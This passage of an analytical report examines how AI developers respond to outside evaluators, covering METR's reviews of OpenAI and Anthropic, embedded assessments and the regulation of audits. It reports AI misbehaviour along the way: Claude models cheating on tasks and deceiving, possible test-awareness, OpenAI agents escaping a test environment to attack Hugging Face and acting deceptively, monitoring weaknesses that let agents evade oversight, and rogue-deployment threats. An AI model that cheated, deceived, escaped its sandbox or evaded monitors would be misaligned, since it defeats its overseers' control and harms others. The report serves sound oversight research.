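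Some errors in the count make developers look better. A public response counts even if no outsider has checked it. For example, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a problem before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, and OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem. But according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), AISI could not properly test the final version. The 1,120 findings also exclude any that never became public, however badly the company handled them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes exit clauses that let a developer block publication of an adverse report, leaving only a statement that a review took place.

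Public responses may overstate or understate how often developers act on reviews done before release. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), an auditing research group, described to NPR a cycle in which evaluators test a model, the developer fixes it, and the model is tested again before anyone decides on release. If the cycle works well, the public sees only the repaired model and may never learn what the evaluators found. Developers probably act on these findings most, because they invited the evaluators in and still have time to change the product.

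The 14% with a documented response is not comparable to the NTSB's 82%, because the NTSB counts recommendations, whereas AI evaluators usually report findings without recommending a response. Leicht noted that evaluators rarely make concrete recommendations about whether or how to release a model, since they know they have little say. If a report shows that a model can help someone break into a computer network, the developer still has to decide whether to block certain requests, restrict access, delay the release or do nothing, and doing nothing would not mean rejecting a recommendation.

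### Testing the same products again

Attribution is easier if someone repeats the original test. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini did this in *Actionable Auditing* (2019), which is still the best-known study of how companies respond to an AI audit.

The original audit, *Gender Shades*, appeared in early 2018. Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Africa and Europe to test commercial software that guesses a person's gender. The software made most of its mistakes on women with darker skin. The audit named IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells Face++. In August 2018 Raji and Buolamwini tested all three again and added Amazon and Kairos.

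| Company | Named in the first audit | Error on darker-skinned women, first audit | Error in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies released new versions, and their error rates on darker-skinned women fell by 18 to 30 percentage points. This is good evidence that the products changed, regardless of what the companies said.

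The comparison is weaker evidence that being named caused the change. Amazon and Kairos had no first score, so they might also have been improving, from an even worse start. The named companies were not chosen at random. IBM's second score was also closer to Kairos's than to Microsoft's, so the difference between named and unnamed companies is less clear than the averages suggest. Still, it would be quite a coincidence if three companies had all made their largest improvements for the group that the audit had highlighted, within months of its publication, for unrelated reasons.

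Later events are harder to attribute to the audits. Amazon disputed the results of the second test. In June 2020 it suspended police use of its facial recognition software, and IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition. Both announcements came during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. The audits had given campaigners some of their best evidence, but the companies might not have acted without the protests. In 2022 Microsoft said it would retire the feature that guessed gender. By then people were asking whether companies should sell such software at all, however accurate it was.

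The improvement did not obviously spread through the industry either. In December 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported that many of the 189 face recognition programs it tested made far more mistakes on some ethnic groups than on others. Those programs were tested on matching faces rather than guessing gender, so the result is only a rough check on the audit's wider influence.

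These companies had a fairly easy problem because the audit gave them a single number to improve, and they could improve it without withdrawing a product or making it less useful to customers. A frontier developer may have no reliable way to remove a dangerous ability from a model, especially if the same ability makes the model good at ordinary programming.

### Data that would separate silence from inaction

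When a company has not responded publicly to a finding, an outsider can learn something about whether it acted on the finding by repeating the original test on the current model. The company's own records would give a fuller answer.

| What the company did | Repeat of the old test | The company's records |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed the fault because of the finding | Fault has gone | A dated change linked to the finding |
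| Fixed it by accident, or for another reason | Fault has gone | A change with no such link |
| Considered the finding and decided against acting | Fault remains | A dated decision, with reasons |
| Ignored it | Fault remains | Nothing |

All four cases could be among the 154. Repeating the published tests would separate the first two from the last two without the companies' help, where the model is still available and the evaluators described their method in enough detail. The repeat tests would also need new versions of the questions, since a developer could train a model to handle the published ones without fixing the underlying fault.

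Records of how AI developers respond to outside findings are hard to obtain. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* attributes this to a lack of reporting culture and infrastructure, and of legal protection for outside evaluators. It proposes adopting the practice in computer security, where researchers send companies standard flaw reports and companies run programmes to receive them. A dated report with a reference number would at least establish that the company knew about the flaw.

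*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an evaluator who finds a serious deficiency should also state what evidence would show that the company had dealt with it. The company would then correct the fault or dispute the finding, and document its reasons. The evaluator would retest the system, checking also for new faults caused by the repair, and anything unresolved would stay visible in the record. An observer could then tell a reasoned refusal from neglect, as the NTSB's files allow for the FAA's responses to its recommendations. The process would work less well for a finding by a university researcher whom the developer had never agreed to answer.

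### What current rules oblige developers to do

As of late 2026, few rules require AI developers to submit to outside review, and fewer require them to respond to the findings.

| Rule | Outside review | Answering or correcting faults | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Expected of signatories for the riskiest models, with exceptions | No duty to answer each finding, but the law behind the code requires developers to reduce serious risks | Voluntary code supporting a binding law |
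| Illinois SB 315 | Annual independent audit for the largest developers | Developer must publish a summary of the audit | Signed July 2026, with audits from January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | None required | None | Approved September 2026 |
| California AB 1405 | None required, but auditors must register | None | Enacted September 2026, with registration by 2029 |
| White House accord | Pledged | None | Signed September 2026, voluntary |

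The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce any serious risks to the public. Developers can show that they comply by following the code of practice. Signatories to the code are expected to bring in independent evaluators unless the model is similar enough to one already shown to be safe, or they have looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The code also calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice, as Charnock and colleagues point out. The Act itself is stronger, because it allows the European Commission to have independent experts evaluate a model, and to require a developer to reduce a serious risk or take the model off the market. An outside finding could therefore lead to an order, but only if the Commission chose to act on it.

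In the United States, California and New York already required large developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, but according to the law firm Akerman, neither state had a clear way to verify that developers follow them. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) write in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the Illinois act goes significantly further, because developers must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. The act covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). It takes effect in January 2027, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the audit requirement begins a year later.

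The auditor's main job will be to check whether the developer keeps the commitments in its own framework, so a developer could make the audit easier to pass by promising less. This is a realistic worry because the Future of Life Institute, which grades AI companies on safety, reported in July 2026 that the largest companies had weakened key commitments (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). The act limits how far a company can go, since every framework must address a list of subjects that includes risk assessment, mitigations, cybersecurity and outside evaluation, but a developer can address a subject while promising little about it.

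California's SB 813 lets the state recognise "independent verification organizations", expert bodies that assess AI systems, if they can show expertise, independence and documented methods. As Kalkar and colleagues explain, it does not require any developer to use one. AB 1405 also regulates the auditors rather than the companies they audit. Connecticut has a pilot scheme that gives companies a mild incentive to be assessed, because those that pass can use the assessment as supporting evidence in civil cases.

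The White House accord came out of a meeting between President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. The companies pledged, among other things, to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. NPR describes the steps as voluntary and says evaluators have no uniform rules to rely on when dealing with much more powerful companies.

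Congress is considering stronger measures. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July 2026, would require very large developers to undergo an assessment every six months by bodies licensed by the Department of Commerce. A separate discussion draft would also provide for licensing such bodies but would override some state AI laws. Anthropic has proposed its own draft, which Kalkar and colleagues criticise for setting too high a threshold for government action. The government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk of a catastrophe that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Many findings that deserve a response from the developer would presumably fall well below that threshold.

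### Whether evaluation matters without regulation

Some critics think the low response rate is unsurprising when companies can ignore evaluators without consequences. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had already argued in *Under the radar* (2024) that evaluations alone are not sufficient.

An adviser to the campaign group ControlAI put the case more harshly in *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*. Apollo Research, one of the main evaluation organisations, had published an account of how its work was meant to reduce risk. The account's first two assumptions were that regulations would require independent audits and would require action after worrying results. The adviser replied that no such regulations existed, and that money and talent had gone into evaluations instead of into getting those regulations passed. As far as the adviser knew, no outside evaluation had ever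 forced a company to do anything.

The critic also objected that evaluators let development continue until someone shows that a particular system is dangerous, when developers should have to prove beforehand that their work is safe. Evaluators cannot supply that proof, and AISI says it does not aim to designate any system as "safe". Finally, the critic doubted that evaluators can be independent when companies decide who gets access, when, and under what confidentiality terms.

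One commenter on the essay pointed out that regulations do exist, including the EU's AI Act and the laws in California and New York, and thought that evaluators had often helped to get them passed. Others argued that good regulation needs working tests and people who can run them. A legislature can more easily make an existing practice compulsory than invent one. The first commenter also compared AI to medicines on the burden of proof. The US Food and Drug Administration gained the power to demand proof of both safety and effectiveness only in 1962, after a disaster, and that power built on earlier rules.

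Events in Illinois give this reply some support. Miles Brundage and his co-authors published their case for frontier AI auditing in January 2026, and AVERI, which Brundage leads, endorsed the bill that became SB 315. Within six months, audits were on their way to becoming compulsory in the state. This does not prove that the evaluators caused the law, but it is roughly the sequence they had predicted. California has begun to build a profession of recognised evaluators without requiring any developer to hire one, which is close to what the critic feared.

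The 25 public responses in the Belfer count are evidence against the idea that evaluations change nothing, though the companies seem to have made nearly all of these changes voluntarily. The count also includes just one binding action among 211 findings, which supports the critic's view that governments seldom force companies to act.

Leicht worries that if evaluators keep publishing alarming results and companies keep releasing the models anyway, everyone will gradually get used to it. When a release then causes no visible damage, sceptics can cite it as a reason to disregard the next warning. He suggests that evaluations should lead to a clear recommendation, anywhere from releasing a model without limits to not releasing it at all, and should make clear whether the concern is about this model or future ones. Outsiders could then see who had been right. He admits that telling a company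 whether to release a product stretches an evaluator's mandate, so the recommendation might have to come from another body. A developer that accepts a test result may well dispute the evaluator's right to recommend whether to release the model.

There are also ways to attach consequences without a law that covers every developer. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits of the AI systems they buy, and that companies selling to them carry explicit insurance against AI risks. An insurer that might have to pay for an accident has good reason to ask what the developer did about an evaluator's finding. These measures would work best on developers that need government contracts and cannot easily cover their own losses, so they may work less well on the richest ones.

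The Illinois audits should eventually provide better evidence on this dispute. Researchers could compare how developers handle findings within the audits' scope and equally serious findings outside it, before and after 2028. If compulsion matters, developers should begin to deal with findings within the scope sooner, while their handling of the others stays about the same. Comparing Illinois with California will not help much, because the same few companies operate in both.

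## Outside reviews of particular AI models and risk reports

For a few outside reviews, the evaluators published what they asked for and what the developer did about it, which shows much more than a count of public responses can. The most detailed of these reviews are by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities.

### The tests of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an "open-weight" model that anyone can download and run. OpenAI can't withdraw or repair copies that people have already downloaded, and some people might fine-tune (further train) theirs to remove the model's refusals or make it better at something harmful. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that before the release, the company itself fine-tuned versions of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that even these did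 not reach what it calls "High" capability.

OpenAI asked METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method. They read an early draft of its paper, which had results from an older model, and had an hour to question the authors. METR made 17 recommendations and marked 6 as urgent. One recommendation was to train the model on material closer to ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can work out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI added a set of procedures with deliberate mistakes. METR also asked how often the model had failed because it refused a task rather than because it couldn't do it, and OpenAI reported more about refusals.

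These were real changes, and METR checked the urgent ones against the published paper. Some could have made the release harder for OpenAI to justify, because a more thoroughly trained model was more likely to reach the "High" level.

The share of the advice that OpenAI took depends on who is counting and which recommendations they include.

| Recommendations | Who judged | Adopted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
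| METR's urgent ones, including partial adoption | METR | 6 of 6 | 100% |
| METR's urgent ones | METR | 5 of 6 | 83% |
| All reviewers' urgent ones | OpenAI | 9 of 12 | 75% |
| All of METR's | OpenAI, according to METR | 9 of 17 | 53% |
| All reviewers' | OpenAI | 11 of 22 | 50% |
| All of METR's | METR | 8 of 17 | 47% |
| METR's less urgent ones | METR | 3 of 11 | 27% |

The totals are slightly inconsistent. If METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations, the other reviewers made only 5, yet they would need to have made 6 of the 12 urgent ones. OpenAI may have merged overlapping requests, and another reviewer may have marked something as urgent that METR had not. The model card gives no separate figure for METR, so readers can't check the 9 of 17 figure.

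### The request for clear thresholds

OpenAI only partly met the urgent request to give clear criteria for "High" capability, including the reason for using ProtocolQA. Its earlier model o3 had beaten the experts' scores on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA, so that one test might decide whether a model counted as "High".

OpenAI explained what ProtocolQA added, but told METR that it reached its decisions through "a holistic process" that included test results, threats and safeguards. METR raised the matter again after the paper came out. OpenAI then said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risks, but did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them.

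OpenAI lists this request among those it implemented, while METR classifies it as partly addressed. That disagreement would explain the difference between 9 and 8, though neither organisation says so.

Using judgement is defensible, since a fixed pass mark can mislead if a test turns out to be faulty. METR accepted that new tests make it hard to set permanent thresholds, and suggested that developers show updated ones to the public or to outside reviewers before each round of testing. But while the thresholds are secret, outsiders can't tell whether gpt-oss stayed well below them. Pre-registration is supposed to show that a company did not choose its standard after seeing the results, but it gives outsiders much less assurance if they can't see what the company registered.

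METR was fairly lenient about another request. It had asked for graphs showing how much better the model did on biology and cyber tests when it could use more computing power. It found such graphs for only one test but counted the request as implemented. OpenAI says in its card that it added graphs for both subjects. A stricter judge might have given OpenAI 4 of 6 on the urgent recommendations.

OpenAI also published its reasons for refusing three recommendations that reviewers had called urgent, none of them on METR's urgent list. It thought two of them would reveal little. The third was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria because it covered real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI replied that dropping it would leave a major gap, and that broader changes to the criteria were out of scope for this release. METR considered the test especially important. The card gives no reasons for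 the other eight recommendations that OpenAI did not act on, although METR says that OpenAI explained its refusals to METR directly.

### Advice that had to fit into 14 business days

OpenAI decided beforehand that the reviewers could recommend additional tests or better ways of bringing out a model's dangerous abilities. Their advice had to be relevant to catastrophic risk, and OpenAI had to be able to carry it out within 14 business days with data it could obtain. An earlier version of the guidelines had also covered mitigations, or ways of reducing the danger. METR suggested a mitigation anyway, with low priority, and did not count it as implemented.

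METR did not consider whether OpenAI should release the model. OpenAI's assumptions about attackers also left out some possibilities. For example, a biology company might retrain the model extensively for its own work and publish the result, which other people could then misuse. Even on the thresholds, OpenAI had asked METR only whether the reasons were clear, not whether they were good.

These limits probably raised the adoption rate, much as auditors can raise theirs by leaving out advice an agency would refuse. If METR had also made ten recommendations that would have taken three months to carry out, and OpenAI had refused them all, the rate by METR's count would have fallen from 47% to 30%.

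The narrow brief was useful in that it helped a small group of reviewers see where their advice was most likely to make a difference, and it discouraged them from designing a research programme for some future model. But a time limit is not a good reason to exclude mitigations, since some take less than 14 days. OpenAI also chose the release date, and a rushed review is riskier for an open-weight model because the company can't add safeguards to other people's copies later.

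METR published its account in October 2025, about two months after the release. Readers could learn how OpenAI had made the decision, but it was too late for them to object.

### Anthropic's revised risk reports

METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic assessed the company's arguments rather than its methods. In the first, METR examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage, such as hiding flaws in code or secretly doing poor safety research. Anthropic shared the full text of its report on 11 February, including passages it kept from the public, and answered more than two dozen questions. METR sent a draft review on 25 February, and Anthropic had revised its report by 3 March.

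METR then published separate reviews of the original and revised texts, so readers can see which objections Anthropic addressed. It did the same in May for part of another Anthropic report, on the risk of AI automating scientific research. The lists of issues in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) and *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) give the following totals.

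| Subject of the review | Open issues with the original text | Issues removed after revision |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage (March) | 8 significant, 15 minor | 2 significant, 6 minor |
| Automated research (May) | 5 significant, 4 minor | 1 significant, 1 minor |

Anthropic's revisions removed 23% of the significant issues and 37% of the minor ones. OpenAI, by contrast, had done much better on METR's urgent recommendations than on the rest. The difference may be chance, since there are so few cases, but the categories also differ. An urgent recommendation might ask for something simple, whereas a significant issue was usually a gap in the evidence.

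Anthropic could address some objections by revising its report. In the original sabotage report, Anthropic argued mainly that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it, was unlikely to give Opus 4.6 dangerous goals. METR objected that a model might acquire such goals at other stages of training. After the revision, METR dropped this objection and moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on Anthropic's claim about training.

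Anthropic could not meet other objections without new research. METR thought Opus 4.6 might recognise when it was being tested and behave differently, and that Anthropic had not studied this enough. It also pointed to bad behaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. While measuring what the models could do, METR had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for its predecessor, though it had not checked the two models in exactly the same way. METR still raised these objections in its review of the revised text, and repeated all nine recommendations. One was to extend the monitoring of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, from 10% to nearly 100%.

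This is not good evidence that Anthropic refused the harder advice, because it had only six days between the draft review and the revised report. That is enough time to rewrite a paragraph but probably not to run a careful experiment. The May review doesn't settle this either, because it covered another report from February. A review of a later report would be a better test, but the blogger thezvi (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust with the power to request an outside review of Anthropic's August 2026 report had not done so.

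METR dropped three of its criticisms after Anthropic answered privately, and reduced a fourth from significant to minor. The fourth concerned a check for training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power. The check had failed to run on 4% of the tasks, but Anthropic's staff had done a basic review and found no sign that those tasks were more worrying than the rest. An outsider with less access might have published the criticism and then counted Anthropic's silence as a failure to respond.

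### A survey with one missing answer

Opus 4.6 was too good for most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. At first, 11 employees said this was unlikely, 3 said it was likely and 2 said it was already possible.

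Anthropic contacted the five participants who had not said "unlikely", then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. It said the five had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

But one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic itself told METR this, and added that the person had clearly been answering a different question. METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It suggested that a more accurate summary would be that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not directly answer.

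METR removed the objection from its updated review, along with a minor one about the word "modest", which was in the survey question but missing from the report. It removed them because it expected Anthropic to make both corrections in a new public version (METR, 2026). This shows that Anthropic accepted the corrections, but not that it made them.

Correcting the count would do little to make the survey more informative, because the lowest answer employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". The result would have looked the same whether all 15 thought the chance was 40% or 0.1%. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people name any percentage.

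The follow-up was also one-sided. Anthropic let the employees who thought the model was highly capable correct any misunderstanding, but apparently not the 11 who had said "unlikely". If two of them had misread the question, their mistakes would have stayed in the result. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

METR also doubted that people can judge how AI affects their own work. In its 2025 trial, experienced programmers thought that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when the tools had made them 19% slower. This suggests that the opinions of Anthropic's employees about their model should not be the main evidence, though it does not suggest that they underrated it, because the programmers' mistake was to overrate the tools.

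METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of such automation. It would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in Anthropic's original report. The review therefore supports Anthropic's conclusion better than its reasoning, and anyone who wanted to use the review symbolically could quote only the agreement. Evidence from public use also isn't available when a developer is deciding whether to release a model. By the time those months had passed, Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither its report nor METR's review covered.

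### Advice and repairs around a release

Sometimes an evaluator advises a developer not to release a model. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive people, studied an early version of Claude Opus 4 before the model's release in May 2025. When deception would help this version achieve its goal, it deceived so often that Apollo advised Anthropic against deploying it inside or outside the company. Anthropic published this advice in the model's system card, which describes its tests and safeguards.

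Anthropic released a later version of the model and said that the early one had been far too willing to follow harmful instructions, that its own staff had found related problems, and that it had since largely fixed them. Anthropic had accidentally left out a set of training examples meant to prevent some of this behaviour.

Anthropic formally followed Apollo's advice, because it did not release the version that Apollo had tested. But companies routinely replace early versions, and Anthropic already had reasons to replace this one. The advice may have made the repairs more urgent without causing them. The evidence that the released version was better came mainly from Anthropic's own tests, and the card includes no second assessment by Apollo. If Apollo had tested the released version in the same way, readers could have seen how much of the problem remained.

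The UK's AI Security Institute, a government evaluator, has taken part in that kind of repeat test. In September 2025 OpenAI described its work with the institute on the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. The institute reported more than a dozen weaknesses. OpenAI responded with engineering changes, stricter policy enforcement and better filters, and the institute continued to test the safeguards as OpenAI strengthened them. Repeated outside testing is stronger evidence of a fix than a company's own statement, though the public account of this testing is still OpenAI's.

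Such weaknesses are probably among the easiest findings for a developer to accept. The evaluator can demonstrate the problem and the company can reproduce it. Both also want the safeguard to work, so their aims are close in Crawford and Sobel's sense. Apollo's advice was harder to check because it depended on what behaviour in artificial situations implied about real ones. OpenAI could also make the repairs and keep its product on sale, which it could not do if it followed advice against a release.

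### Time, access and useful tests

The complaint about chatbot-style tests in OpenAI's May 2026 playbook reflects the growing use of models as agents that work on long tasks with tools. A poor score on an unrealistic test may show only that the evaluator set the model up badly. METR would agree with much of this, since 7 of its 17 recommendations on gpt-oss were about getting the model to show its full ability.

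Evaluators reply that they need time and access to do this. METR said it ran its 2025 tests of o3 in a relatively short time with only simple tools, and that more effort might have produced better results from the model. In an earlier review, METR had good access but still had to take many of Anthropic's answers on trust, and it warned that its methods would not work against a developer who tried to game them.

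Developers find it hard to give reviewers time. METR took more than seven weeks, from 6 March to 27 April, to prepare its reviews of one section of Anthropic's report. If every pre-release review took that long, a company that updates its models every few months would have to delay its products a lot or start the reviews much earlier. OpenAI's 14 business days are less than three weeks. But some questions, such as what a developer's thresholds should be and how to word a staff survey, can be settled without a finished model. Outsiders could review those between releases, when a delay would matter much less.

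### What the developer allows the public to read

All these METR reviews went through the developer before publication. A nondisclosure agreement required METR to get OpenAI's approval for its account of the gpt-oss tests. OpenAI asked METR to remove a reference to differences between the draft and published versions of the paper, because OpenAI considers drafts confidential. METR said that the edit did not change its conclusions. But the removed passage was about OpenAI's thresholds, so readers know less about how OpenAI handled the one urgent request that it did not fully meet.

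Anthropic could veto publication of METR's reviews, but it let METR announce that the reviews were under way. This made a veto less attractive, because people would have noticed if a review never appeared. METR reworded one minor point about how Anthropic had trained Opus 4.6, and otherwise reported no redactions.

Developers have good reasons to keep some things private, but readers can put more trust in a redaction that an outsider has seen and criticised. Anthropic explained that it had redacted text that could help people misuse its models or reveal commercially sensitive information. METR read all five redacted passages in the sabotage report and agreed that publishing them would have had some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk, but it thought Anthropic could safely have released part of one.

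When developers can veto publication, published reviews are also a poor guide to how often they take advice. If a developer follows most of the advice in six of ten reviews and blocks three of the other four, the public will see a rate of 86% (six of seven) when the true figure is 60%. There is no sign that OpenAI or Anthropic has blocked a METR review, but outsiders would not necessarily know.

METR wants to limit developers to redacting sensitive information. It came closer to this with its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies had no right to approve the report's publication, and METR stated that they had not made it leave out anything important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

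## Evaluators working inside AI companies

In 2026 a few AI developers began letting outside evaluators work on their premises, much as wartime commands had taken in civilian scientists. Evaluators inside a company can read its code and question its staff, so they can find faults that nobody could find by testing a finished model from outside. The company might also adopt more of their advice, since they can explain findings to the people who have to act on them. There is already good evidence that working inside helps evaluators find faults, but it is much harder to judge whether companies adopt more of their advice, because the companies control a lot of what the public learns.

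In the first embedded assessment, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. METR says an Anthropic employee initiated the exercise, so at least one person at the company wanted the findings from the start.

### Four companies that could leave quietly

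METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May, examined whether AI agents working inside a developer could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The report covered the month from 16 February. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, which then decided what private information of its own could appear in the public one. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them very hard to stop.

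A company could also withdraw at any time before it approved the use of its information, and METR would not reveal that the company had taken part. Companies other than the four listed may therefore have joined and then withdrawn.

This means a developer loses very little by leaving. Suppose people think there is a 20% chance that a particular developer joined, and that 30% of developers who join will leave when they see the findings. If that developer is missing from the report, the chance that it joined and left is 0.06 ÷ 0.86, or about 7%, so people learn very little from its absence. If METR had named the participants at the start, everyone would have known who had left, but some of the four might then have refused to join.

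METR disclosed what it gave up to keep the companies' cooperation. It objected to redactions only when they seemed important. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Leaving out weak claims is good practice, but comparisons can put useful pressure on companies, as the *Gender Shades* audit probably did. A reader commented under METR's summary that the company could do without the evaluation more easily than the evaluator could do without the relationship.

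The summary describes the risks and the terms of the exercise, but not what each company did with its private report. The exercise is therefore good evidence that four competitors would let evaluators in on these terms, but little evidence of how they take up the findings.

### Six days after an attack

In July 2026 some of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate on its premises. The two organisations had planned to stay two days, but the data they received had gaps, and OpenAI invited them back twice to examine more data and run further experiments. They spent six days there in total.

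The extra visits modestly support the case for working on site, because the investigators could tell OpenAI what information was missing and get some of it. An academic studying the incident from published documents would have had to work around the gaps.

The investigators could not question the main model involved. OpenAI said that it had deactivated this model after the attack and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators also had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. For this work, they relied mostly on a model that had itself played a minor part in the incident. In one case, an AI analyst failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively, and the human investigators had to correct the account.

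METR had already described what a thorough investigation would involve, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators would be able to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, see complete transcripts and interview staff. They could then try to trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's planned remedies would work. METR thought this might take weeks or months, though a narrower investigation could establish the basic facts sooner.

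OpenAI agreed to something closer to the narrower kind. Some readers complained that it had limited the investigators to seven questions about a single week in July, so the investigators could not say why the agents had behaved this way or whether they had done so at other times. OpenAI set this limit on scope before there were any findings to dispute. The limit was reasonable for a quick inquiry, but investigators who are not allowed to study the cause of a behaviour can hardly recommend changes to the training that produced it.

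After the attack, OpenAI restricted access to the main model. On 18 August, according to Axios, it announced that it had paused some training for two weeks. It also planned to monitor more of its agents' written reasoning. Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) reports that by October the company claimed to have expanded its work with independent evaluators and strengthened its monitoring of AI during training.

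These changes are hard to count as uptake of the investigators' findings. The investigators published their report on 26 August, after OpenAI had announced the pause. They may well have told the company what they were finding before then, but OpenAI already had a strong reason to act because its agents had broken into another company.

### Fixes that nobody outside has checked

A second exercise at OpenAI overlapped with the investigation. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. The researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI accompanied them on site and lent them devices that stayed in the building.

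According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, the evaluators found several new weaknesses, some of which could have let agents avoid monitoring or exceed their permissions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary in October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had redacted, although they could in some earlier evaluations.

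OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, and said publicly that the "findings helped strengthen safeguards". This is one of the clearest cases of a developer crediting embedded evaluators with a change, but they had not verified the patches. The phrase "affecting its production safeguards" may exclude some of the weaknesses. Without the full report, outsiders can't tell how many weaknesses there were or how serious any excluded ones might be.

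OpenAI says it fixed all of these faults, but it adopted only about half of the recommendations from METR's review of gpt-oss. Closer access may have helped, but it is also easier for a developer to repair a faulty safeguard than to publish its risk thresholds. A fairer comparison would use similar faults, some reported by evaluators inside the company and others by evaluators outside it.

The evaluators needed internal code and documents to test the system as they did, so access affected what they could find. Access therefore also limits which findings an organisation can adopt.

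### A consulting firm and a nonprofit

In September the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI committed their companies to hosting embedded evaluators. On 18 September, six days after its own commitment, Anthropic announced the consulting firm Accenture as its first partner. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards and assess alignment, meaning whether models behave as their developers intend. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) promises access comparable to an employee's, but adds that there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

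Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, or about $400 million a year between them. By comparison, METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August, according to its *Updates*. The partnership could therefore do a lot to relieve the shortage of qualified evaluators. It is also non-exclusive, so Accenture can work for other developers and Anthropic can bring in other evaluators.

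An evaluator's financial ties to the company it assesses are an obvious concern. *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, in The Straits Times, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, though Anthropic says funding should eventually come from governments or a shared pool. The two companies had also announced a commercial partnership in December 2025 to help businesses adopt Anthropic's models. On the day the evaluation arrangement was announced, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter asking that embedded evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess, a condition Accenture seems not to meet.

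A large firm like Accenture, which has thousands of other customers, may survive an angry client more easily than a small specialist evaluator that depends on a few developers for nearly everything it studies. But an Accenture manager who hoped to sell more of Anthropic's models could have a reason to soften a report.

Anthropic was also in talks with METR, which would use its own funds. METR is funded mainly by donations and takes none from AI companies or employees of frontier developers. It does accept many free tokens, the units in which developers sell the use of their models. The Hugging Face investigation alone used about $400,000 worth at list prices, at OpenAI's expense. METR would find this work much harder without the free tokens, though they aren't a fee for a favourable report. Critics have also questioned METR's independence because of its personal connections. David Sacks,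 a former White House adviser on AI, pointed to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

On 9 October, OpenAI said that it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors and would give details in the coming weeks.

### The evidence Anthropic removed

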